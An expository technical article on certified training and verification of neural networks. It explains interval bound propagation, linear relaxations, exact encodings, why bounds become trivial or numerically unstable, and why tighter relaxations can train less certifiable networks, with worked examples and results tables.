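# Trivial and numerically unstable bounds in certified neural network training

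## What a certified bound is and how it becomes useless

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, not just test, that a network behaves as its users need. The usual worry is that a tiny change to an input can change the answer. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), an overview of the field, shows a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a classifier reads as green once a single pixel changes. Nobody can test every altered photograph, so a proof has to cover all of them at once. It does so with a certified bound, which is an upper or lower limit on some quantity, proven to hold for every permitted change. The quantity may be the network's output or, when the training data changes, one of the network's parameters (the numbers that training sets).

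A certified bound can be correct but useless. It may be too wide to show whether the property being checked holds, or the computer may return infinity where the formula has a finite value. Whether either problem occurs depends largely on the encoding, which is the way the network and the property are written as constraints.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

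z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

ReLU, a standard activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs are logits, the raw scores a classifier gives its classes, and the network picks the class with the higher score. The original input is (0, 0), and each coordinate can change by up to 1. This limit is the perturbation radius, ε, and the allowed inputs fill a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. The verifier must determine whether y₁ ≥ y₂ everywhere in the square.

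*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), states the general problem as a minimisation. For each rival class, the task is to find the smallest value, over all permitted inputs, of the true class's logit minus the rival's. If all these minima are positive, no permitted change alters the prediction.

The property holds because the margin y₁ − y₂ equals 3z₃ + z₄, and neither term can be negative. But the margin is exactly 0 on the quarter of the square where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, since both first-layer neurons output zero there and both logits are 0. The stricter property y₁ > y₂ would therefore be false.

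The same network's output y₁ never exceeds 6.5, since its true maximum is 6, at the corner (1, −1). But a mechanical method has more trouble verifying this.

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verifier can return true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can certify every true property given enough time.

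Neither virtue is worth much alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that attacks the network and answers "true" whenever the attack fails is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, since attacks on a robust network always fail. It is not sound, because an attack can miss. (The vocabulary wobbles between papers. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, keep "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete and "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete, whereas Li and colleagues speak freely of incomplete verification.)

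Complete methods solve the exact problem, which is NP-complete, and the standard ones can take exponential time. Incomplete methods instead compute a lower bound on the margin, which is quick but often too loose. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method certifies. They write that for networks produced by ordinary training, verifiers "either need a long running time or output trivial bounds".

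The usual metric is certified accuracy, the share of test points for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right class under every permitted perturbation. It depends on the verifier as well as the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and a robust point that the verifier cannot settle in that time is not counted as certified. Certified accuracy can therefore be lower than the true share of robust points, but not higher if the verifier is sound.

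### Intervals, relaxations and exact encodings

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, give the standard rules:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Subtraction takes each end of the first interval minus the opposite end of the second, so the widths of the two intervals add, as they do in addition. Multiplication needs all four products of the endpoints because the signs can differ. For example, the products for [−1, 2] × [−3, 1] are 3, −1, −6 and 2, so the result is [−6, 3]. For an increasing function such as ReLU, the values at the two ends are enough. Division works only if the divisor's interval excludes zero.

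Each rule gives the exact range when its two operands vary independently, but the range can be too wide when they depend on each other. If x lies in [2, 3], the subtraction rule puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The rule doesn't use the fact that both operands are the same number.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules through a network one operation at a time. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each range over [−2, 2], so z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 2], and y₁ lies in [0, 8]. But y₁ can't reach 8, because that would require z₁ = z₂ = 2 and therefore x₁ = 2, which is outside the square. This looseness tends to compound with depth. However, IBP is fast. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, it maps an interval with centre μ and radius r to one with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. This takes two matrix products instead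 of the one in an ordinary forward pass. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

A relaxation is a larger, simpler set that contains every value the network can take. A linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs instead of two constants, so it keeps more information. Suppose the input h of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u. Then the output is at most u(h − l)/(u − l) and at least αh, for any slope α from 0 to 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper bound is h/2 + 1. Applying this bound to z₁ and z₂ gives y₁ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7 on the square. This is tighter than 8 because the two x₂ terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation. Researchers call a ReLU whose input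 can change sign "unstable", which is unrelated to numerical instability. CROWN is a widely used linear relaxation method.

An exact encoding gives up nothing. It turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, together with four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≤ uδ, z ≥ h, z ≤ h − l(1 − δ)

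Setting δ = 0 forces z = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces z = h, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. An exact solver that maximises y₁ under them finds 6. To check whether y₁ ≥ y₂, Kwiatkowska and Zhang encode the opposite, y₁ < y₂, and a solver finds that no point in the square satisfies it. The encoding needs finite values of l and u, which usually come from a faster method such as interval arithmetic. Tight values make the problem much easier to solve.

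Branch and bound falls between the quick methods and the exact encoding. It splits a problem into pieces and bounds each piece separately. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a verifier either splits the input region or fixes an unstable ReLU to on or off, and this restores the completeness that relaxations lack. In the example, cutting the square at x₂ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0 lets even plain intervals, the loosest method, prove the property. The upper limits on y₁ in the three strips are 6.5, 5.5 and 5.

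### Trivial, unstable and unsound

A trivial bound, which some papers call vacuous, is true but too wide to decide the property. In numbers: y₁ ≤ 8 is correct, and it leaves open whether y₁ ≤ 6.5. The relaxed limit of 7 is tighter and equally trivial. Yet the same intervals place y₁ in [0, 8] and y₂ in [−20, 0], which is enough to prove y₁ ≥ y₂. A bound is trivial only relative to a property, and its width alone does not tell. (When Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls a certifier vacuous, the charge is broader: the certifier certifies no input whatever.)

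A numerically unstable bound has a sound formula, but its computed value overflows, diverges or depends on rounding. Suppose two logits both lie in [80, 90]. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the first class at most e⁹⁰/(e⁹⁰ + e⁸⁰), or about 0.99995. But in single precision, the 32-bit number format common in deep learning, the exponential of anything above about 88 overflows to infinity, as Lorenz and colleagues note in *FullCert*. The computer then divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Dividing top and bottom by e⁹⁰ first gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), which is the same quantity and doesn't overflow. The problem is the way the fraction was written, although a tighter relaxation might also have avoided it by keeping the logits below 88. Divergence happens more slowly, as the limits on a parameter widen at every training step until they overflow or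 are too wide to be useful.

An unsound result is a "proof" of something false. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the result is 0, and a verifier that ignores rounding error would wrongly certify that the expression is at most 0.5. A proof can also fail when the verifier reasons correctly about exact arithmetic but the deployed network rounds.

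People confuse these failures because the same loose or careless computation can cause all of them, but each looks different to a user. A trivial bound appears as "unknown", an unstable one often appears as an infinity or an error, and an unsound result looks exactly like success. One failure can also turn into another. Under the usual floating-point rules, every "less than" test on "not a number" is false, so a program that reports failure only when the lower limit is less than zero will treat an undefined limit as a certificate.

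### Two things called certified training

Researchers use the phrase "certified training" for two different activities. *FullCert*, by Lorenz and colleagues, notes that the older usage "may cause confusion with our method". The same three researchers then used the phrase in their own sense in the subtitle of *MIBP-Cert* (2024), the paper on their next method.

In the older sense, certified training protects a network against changed inputs by putting bounds into the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Kaulen and colleagues write the idea as an inequality:

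max L(f(x′), y) ≤ L(−m, y)

The maximum is over all permitted inputs x′, L is the loss, y is the true class, and m holds the proven lower limits on the logit margins. Training minimizes the right-hand side. Adversarial training, which is better known, searches for inputs with high loss instead. It can therefore underestimate the maximum, and it provides no guarantee for the resulting network.

The bound in the loss is only a training signal. A verifier certifies the finished network separately, so designers can use an unsound loss without invalidating the certificate. For example, SABR, one of the strongest current methods, propagates only a small box inside the permitted region. Kaulen and colleagues state explicitly that this makes its loss unsound.

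We call the newer sense training-run certification. It bounds all the parameters that a training run could produce when the training data may change, through poisoning by an attacker or through measurement error. *FullCert* covers every dataset within distance ε of the given one. A prediction on a test point is certified if the models trained on these datasets all give the right class. The term certified accuracy is also used here, for the share of test points that pass.

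Nobody can train on infinitely many datasets, so the methods compute a set that contains every reachable parameter vector and then check the prediction over that whole set. Sosnin and colleagues call this set a valid parameter-space domain. Their framework covers training examples that are altered within limits, removed or replaced. Its certificates hold only if the order of the data, the starting parameters and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed.

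In training-run certification the bound is the certificate, so, unlike in SABR, an unsound step anywhere in the run can void the guarantee. A bound is trivial when its parameter set is so wide that it includes models that disagree about the test point. The choice of encodings is much as before. *FullCert* uses intervals. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) uses zonotopes, a kind of convex polytope that can record how quantities vary together. *MIBP-Cert* encodes each training step exactly, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general framework that is sound and complete for standard, unmodified training. Certifying a training run is harder than verifying a finished network because a prediction takes one forward pass, while training chains together many forward and backward passes, and any looseness in the bounds after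 one pass carries into the next.

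## How interval bounds widen from layer to layer

The subtraction rule's wrong result for x − x matters in a network because each input feeds many neurons, whose outputs later layers add and subtract. The same x therefore appears in many different sums, and the interval rules let it take a different value in each.

### A two-input example

In the paper on MIBP-Cert, Lorenz and colleagues use an example small enough to work through by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both start at 1 and can change by up to 1, so each lies in [0, 2]. The network computes:

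x₃ = x₁ + x₂, x₄ = x₁ − x₂

x₅ = ReLU(x₃), x₆ = ReLU(x₄)

x₇ = −x₅ + x₆

Under interval bounds, x₃ lies in [0, 4] and x₄ in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, x₅ lies in [0, 4] and x₆ in [0, 2]. The last step adds [−4, 0] and [0, 2], which gives [−4, 2] for the output.

The true range of x₇ is [−4, 0]. If x₁ is at least x₂, then x₇ = −(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂, which runs from −4 to 0. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then x₆ is zero and x₇ = −(x₁ + x₂), which stays within the same limits. An output of 2 is impossible because it would need both x₅ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and x₆ = 2, which requires x₁ to be 2.

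Every interval before the last one was exact, so the error came from storing the intervals for x₃ and x₄ separately. The possible pairs (x₃, x₄) form a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 0) and (2, −2) and an area of 8. The two intervals describe the rectangle around it, which has an area of 16. Half of the rectangle corresponds to no input, and the false maximum of 2 comes from a corner in that half.

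An overly wide bound on x₇ also widens the bound on the gradient. The example trains with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − x₇), whose slope is −1 when x₇ is at most 1 and 0 when it is larger. The slope is −1 throughout the true range of x₇, but the interval [−4, 2] allows both values, so a certificate for the training run would have to account for a slope of 0 that never occurs.

### How widths multiply

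IBP multiplies the radii going into a layer by |W| because, in the worst case, every input shifts the output in the same direction. For a single layer whose inputs move independently, the resulting radius is exact. The bounds start to loosen at the second layer. Without ReLUs, two layers are equivalent to one multiplication by W₂W₁, so the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, but layer-by-layer intervals give |W₂||W₁|ε. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove the same formula for any number of linear layers. The layer-by-layer radius can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

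In the example above (leaving out the ReLUs), x₁ reaches the output along two paths, with weights −1 and +1. These cancel, so x₁ has no effect. Both paths from x₂ have weight −1, so they add up to −2. The exact radius is 0 + 2 = 2, while the interval radius is 2 + 2 = 4.

Repeated layers can make this much worse. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, rescale a classic example in which a two-number state goes through the same update again and again. Each update rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 0.85 times its length, and adds an input of at most ε/2 to each coordinate. Because of the shrinking, the true state never gets farther than about 4.7ε from the origin. But a rotated square needs a larger upright square around it, and the interval radius grows by 20% per step before the new input is added. After t steps it is:

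2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1)

At t = 50 that is about 22,700ε. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

### Exploding bounds at initialization

A network has random weights at the start of training, so the average growth in interval width per layer is easy to calculate. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) call this growth the difference gain, which is the average width of the intervals entering one layer's ReLUs divided by the same average for the previous layer.

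Take a neuron with n inputs and random weights w that are as likely to be negative as positive. Its average interval width is n times the average of |w| times the average width of its inputs. Those inputs have just passed through a ReLU, which halves the average width. To see why, take the interval [−1, 3], which has width 4. ReLU turns it into [0, 3], with width 3. Its mirror image, [−3, 1], becomes [0, 1], with width 1. Symmetric weights make the two equally likely, and their average width is 2. The gain is therefore:

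gain = (n/2) × average of |w|

For normally distributed weights with variance 1/n, the average of |w| is √(2/(πn)), and the gain is √(n/(2π)). With n = 1,000, the gain is 12.6 per layer, so the widths grow by a factor of about 320,000 over five layers.

Weights are commonly initialized with a variance of about 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron. This choice, often called Xavier initialization, keeps ordinary signals at a stable size. In an ordinary forward pass, the n terms in a neuron's sum have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is only about √n times as large as a typical term. Interval widths are multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, so their terms can't cancel and the sum grows in proportion to n. Weights that suit ordinary training are therefore too large for intervals by a factor of roughly √n.

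Shi and colleagues checked the calculation on an untrained seven-layer convolutional network, averaging 100 random draws for each kind of weights:

| Initial weights | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, normal | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Kaiming, normal | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
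| Scaled for gain 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row matches √(n/2π) at every size. The uniform weights in the first row have a third of the variance of those in the second, and a gain of √n/4. Even so, multiplying their gains from the first hidden layer of this network to the last gives a factor of about 117,000. Kaiming initialization, designed to suit ReLU networks better, uses larger weights and so makes the bounds even wider.

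### From long warm-up to short

The early remedy was a warm-up schedule, in which training begins with the ordinary loss and then gradually raises ε from zero to its target, so that the weights can adapt before the intervals become wide. Without warm-up, certified training often diverged or got stuck at a useless solution. The schedules were very long. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2018 IBP method trained for 3,200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A 2020 method that combined intervals with linear relaxations needed 2,000 epochs, of which 900 were warm-up.

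Shi and colleagues saw this as an expensive way of finding better initial weights. They replaced most of it with three changes.

The first sets the standard deviation of the weights to √(2π)/n, which makes the gain exactly 1. For n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.0025 instead of 0.032. This also shrinks ordinary signals, whose variance falls by a factor of n/π per layer, or about 320 for n = 1,000. That can hurt the early epochs, when ε is still small and training is close to ordinary training.

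The second change is batch normalization after every layer, where earlier certified training had used it only in some. It rescales each neuron's values to a stable mean and variance, which the method computes from unperturbed data. It also helps prevent training from narrowing the bounds just by switching neurons off. A ReLU that is off for every permitted input outputs exactly zero, so its interval has no width. In one comparison, 90.6% of the ReLUs were always off without normalization and 75.9% with it.

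The third is a pair of regularizers, or penalties added to the loss. One applies when the average width at a layer exceeds twice the width at the input, and the other keeps active and inactive neurons in balance. Both fade out as ε reaches its target. The width penalty depends on normalization, since otherwise training could lower it by making all the network's outputs small.

With these changes, 160 epochs were enough to beat the earlier schedules on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best run had a verified error (the share of test points that interval bounds could not prove correct) of 65.03%, compared with 66.62% for the 2,000-epoch method and 68.44% for the original IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, verified error was 82.36% after 80 epochs, compared with 84.14% for the best earlier result after 800 epochs. Shi and colleagues estimate that training took 20 to 60 times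 less computation overall.

The individual contributions are less flattering to the theory. On the 160-epoch schedule, average verified error was 69.43% without normalization and 67.01% with it in every layer. Adding the rescaled weights alone raised the error slightly, to 67.63%. The regularizers without the rescaled weights brought it to 66.34%, and everything together to 65.58%. So normalization did most of the work, and the weights with a gain of 1 helped only in combination with the regularizers. (Shi and colleagues did find a clearer benefit from these weights in a deeper network, where the explosion is more severe.)

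Kaulen and colleagues report that all the leading methods now use Shi's regularization, but their results partly reverse the move to short schedules. When they tuned every setting automatically, plain IBP often did best with longer warm-up and ramp-up phases than its recent users had chosen. SABR, which propagates only a small box, did best with a longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10 but a shorter one on Tiny ImageNet. They also found that results at larger perturbation radii have improved only marginally since IBP training began.

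### Narrow bounds and tight bounds

Scaling down a layer's weights narrows the intervals but doesn't make the network easier to certify. Halving all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network without bias terms halves the true outputs, the output intervals and the lower bound on the margin. If that lower bound was negative, it stays negative. Rescaling can therefore make a bound numerically stable while leaving it trivial.

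To separate the two effects, Mao and colleagues measure tightness, which is the exact radius of the output divided by the radius computed with interval bounds. A tightness of 1 means the interval bounds are exact. The two-input example without its ReLUs has a tightness of 2/4 = 0.5. Scaling the weights multiplies both radii by the same factor, so it doesn't change the tightness.

For a random network with two linear layers, d neurons between them, and normally distributed weights, the expected tightness is about √(π/(2d)). With d = 500 it is 0.056, which means that the intervals are about 18 times too wide. ReLUs improve tightness by a factor of about √2, but it falls exponentially with depth. Because the expected tightness doesn't depend on the variance of the weights, Shi's initialization can't improve it.

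Mao and colleagues also show when interval bounds are perfectly tight for two linear layers. All paths between any given input and output must have the same sign, with zero counting as either. Non-negative weights satisfy this automatically but limit what a network can represent. Other sign patterns work too, but there are few of them, so the condition leaves a network much less free to fit the data. If a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its combined weight matrix can be chosen freely. For d = 10, 19 of the 100 signs are free, and they determine the other 81.

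IBP training pushes the weights in this direction anyway. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks and under some technical conditions, that reducing the part of the loss caused by the perturbation does not reduce tightness. They then measured it in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | ε | Tightness | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
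| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

IBP-R uses intervals only as a mild penalty, and its accuracy figures come from earlier work. Within each radius, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises, but the effect of tightness on certified accuracy depends on the radius. At the smaller radius, the tightest network has the lowest certified accuracy, because a stronger verifier checks the finished network and can certify it without nearly exact intervals. At the larger radius, SABR and IBP are both almost perfectly tight, and both have higher certified accuracy than IBP-R.

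The same measure helps to explain which architectures people use. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, and intervals could certify the largest share of training points at seven layers, which is also the depth of the field's standard test network. Adding width was safer than adding depth, because tightness falls only with the square root of the width. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28%, a small gain but comparable to several years of progress in training methods. With plain IBP at 8/255, however, certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%.

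### Properties that intervals cannot prove

Some failures remain however well the weights are chosen. Consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle one should get a positive output and the other two a negative one. The function 1 − |x| does this, and it is right for every perturbation smaller than 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points. As a network it is:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

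On the interval [−r, r], both ReLUs have the range [0, r]. Only one of them can be above zero at a time, but interval arithmetic bounds each one separately, as if both could equal r at once, so the lower bound is 1 − 2r instead of 1 − r. The proof around the middle point fails once r reaches 0.5.

A better network could do better, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network of any shape lets intervals certify these three points at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the sign changes. They show that whenever two inputs give the same output, some smaller interval strictly between them has interval bounds that include this output. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has bounds that include 0, so the network can't be certified as positive there.

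The impossibility applies only to the full radius. A 2020 result cited by Mirman and colleagues shows that, for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has interval bounds that are just as close. A suitable network can therefore bring the provable radius arbitrarily close to 1.

The result for networks with one hidden layer is more damaging. If points are two units apart with alternating labels, interval bounds cannot prove that any such network is robust at radius α on all of them once there are 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). At half the maximum radius, nine points are already too many. Yet for any set of labelled points on a line, there is a one-hidden-layer network that is robust at every radius up to the maximum, even when intervals can't prove it. Networks with two hidden layers can again approximate a function and keep their interval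 bounds close, so the way a function is written as a network affects what intervals can prove about it. Rewriting an arbitrary network into a provable form is NP-hard.

Mirman and colleagues present these theorems as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between certified accuracy, which was about 60%, and ordinary accuracy, which was above 95%. That claim seems too strong, because the benchmark radii aren't set at half the distance to the nearest image of another class, and the networks have many layers. The loss of accuracy that Mao and colleagues measured as training forces the signs to agree is closer to what happens in practice.

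### Keeping the dependencies

Another approach is to change the arithmetic. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, point out that intervals are far from optimal even for linear networks. They adapt two older techniques that resist wrapping and are exact for such networks. One, affine arithmetic, writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If x lies in [0, 1], it becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies in [−1, 1]. Subtracting x from itself then gives 0, because the two copies of e cancel. Linear relaxations keep dependencies in a similar way.

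A slower option is to solve an optimization problem for each neuron to find the smallest and largest values it can take. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes this as a way to tighten interval bounds that have widened through the layers. Because interval bounds are easy to differentiate, the paper also adds penalties on them to training, much as Shi and colleagues did.

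Xie and Alanwar study when plain intervals are good enough for sequence models. These models update an internal state with each token (a word or piece of a word), so a long text acts like a very deep network. In Mamba and some similar models, each update multiplies every number in the state by its own factor between 0 and 1, so no signs conflict and nothing rotates. Once the intervals for these factors are known, repeating the update doesn't make the bounds any looser.

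Models that rotate their state behave like the 45-degree example. Xie and Alanwar trained two of them and bounded each with ordinary intervals and then with discs, using the same weights and documents. A disc replaces a pair of intervals and keeps its shape when it rotates. They measured looseness as the ratio of the margin the bounds gave up to the margin a tiny perturbation can really remove. For intervals, this ratio was about 4.8 × 10⁶⁵ with no extra text, and with 1,024 or more extra tokens the bounds overflowed 64-bit arithmetic on almost every document. For discs, the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length, and in the limit of endless text the bounds certified 89% of the documents for one model and 93.5% for the other. The perturbation was only 10⁻⁸, so these results test the bounds but provide little evidence about realistic attacks.

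The individual steps can be loose even where repeating them adds no further looseness. The ratio ranged from 508 to 178,000 in the models without rotation, which had ordinary training, and from 1.65 to 2.01 after certified training.

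## Why a tighter relaxation can train a worse network

Linear relaxations keep some of the dependencies that intervals lose, and the best verifiers use them on trained networks. But training with them has often produced networks that are harder to certify than those trained with intervals. The cause seems to be how the bounds change as training updates the weights.

### One ReLU with an input between −1 and 1

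A network with a single ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the ReLU's input h = x − y lies in [−1, 1] and its output z lies in [0, 1]. The network's output, y + z, equals max(x, y), so it never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic bounds y and z separately, so it allows a sum of 2, which would require y = 1 in the first term and y = 0 in the second.

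On [−1, 1], the upper line of a linear relaxation joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives z ≤ (h + 1)/2. The common methods differ mainly in what they put underneath:

| Relaxation | Lower limit on z | Upper limit on z | Enclosed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepZ | h/2 | (h + 1)/2 | 1 |
| CROWN | 0 or h | (h + 1)/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | both 0 and h | (h + 1)/2 | 1/2 |

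The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no method that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter. But keeping two lower lines per neuron can make the number of constraints grow exponentially with depth. CROWN, which is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, keeps only one lower line. For an input range [l, u], it uses z ≥ 0 if −l ≥ u and z ≥ h otherwise, because that choice encloses the smaller area.

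As in the earlier two-layer example, substituting the line for z before putting in any numbers lets some terms cancel:

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

In a deeper network, the method repeats this substitution backwards, layer by layer. For an upper bound, it replaces a neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It inserts the limits on the network's inputs only once the formula contains no other variables.

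Relaxations such as DeepZ are not always tighter than intervals. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs in [−1, 1]. The true range is [0, 2]. Intervals give [0, 4] and DeepZ gives [−1, 3], so DeepZ has a tighter upper bound but a looser lower bound. hBox, which uses interval bounds for unstable ReLUs and exact formulas everywhere else, is strictly tighter than intervals.

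### Tighter bounds, less certifiable networks

Jovanović and colleagues ranked the relaxations by tightness on a network with standard training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They tried to certify the test images with each relaxation at 100 radii from 0 to 0.07, and scored its tightness as the area under the curve of certified images against radius. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the same relaxation used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for convolutional networks, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and ε = 8/255 on SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP here uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

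| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

On MNIST and FashionMNIST the ranking is almost exactly reversed. In experiments of this kind, intervals did worse than another method only once, with 40.4% against 41.1% for CROWN-IBP on a fully connected network for FashionMNIST.

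hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so it can certify every input that intervals can certify, on any network. The best network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best network for intervals. Training with hBox failed to find that network, so the optimization must be at fault rather than the bounds.

Certifying each network with its own relaxation might have distorted the ranking. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used the same strong verifier for every network instead. On a small convolutional network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, intervals still ranked first at 91.23%, with DeepPoly close behind at 90.04%.

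### Jumps and bends

Jovanović and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights should cause only a small change in the bound. CROWN lacks it, and the input range [−1, 1] is exactly where the trouble occurs. Consider a network with one weight w:

f(x) = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1]

The ReLU's input lies in [w − 1, w + 1]. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses z ≥ 0, and its lower bound on f is 1, the true minimum. When w is positive, CROWN switches to z ≥ x + w, and the lower bound becomes w. At w = 0.01, the bound is 0.01, although the true minimum is still 1. Interval bounds give 1 on both sides of w = 0.

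Training follows the slope of the bound, which gives no information about the jump. An optimizer that starts at w = 0.01 and maximizes the bound will increase w, and the bound will rise slowly toward 1, even though a tiny decrease in w would have raised it to 1 immediately. A large network has many neurons that can cause such jumps. The hBox bound also jumps, at the point where a ReLU becomes stable and its exact formula replaces the interval, but interval and DeepZ bounds never do.

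The second explanation is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose training shifts the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient. Interval and hBox bounds then consist of pieces that are linear in δ. The slope of DeepZ's lines is u/(u − l), a fraction that depends on the weights, and later layers add and multiply these fractions. With two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, a bound from DeepZ or CROWN can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. For CROWN-IBP the limit is 20,100. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

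Every relaxation except intervals has at least one of the two defects, which fits the table. But it would fit many other explanations as well, because the five methods differ in several ways at once. A more controlled experiment used intervals that Jovanović and colleagues had deliberately loosened. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a constant ω at both ends. The other widened it by a varying amount, never more than ω, that jumped as the weights changed. The second version is always tighter, so any harm it does must come from the jumps. With ω = 2 on MNIST, average certified accuracy over four runs was:

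| Version | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Constant widening | 73.4 |
| Few jumps | 78.3 |
| Ten times as many | 75.6 |
| A hundred times | 68.0 |
| A thousand times | 11.3 |

The last figure is what a network gets when training collapses, so jumps can ruin training. But the benefit of the extra tightness outweighs the harm from a few jumps. At ω = 0.01 the versions were about equal.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the existing relaxations, but none of the repairs outperformed intervals. For example, making CROWN always use z ≥ h removes the switch between lower lines but introduces a new jump where a ReLU turns off. Removing that jump too makes the bound much looser. Because each repair changed more than one property, the experiments don't show how much of the paradox each property causes. The sensitivity figures are only upper limits and cover changes to the first layer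 alone.

### Smoothing the loss

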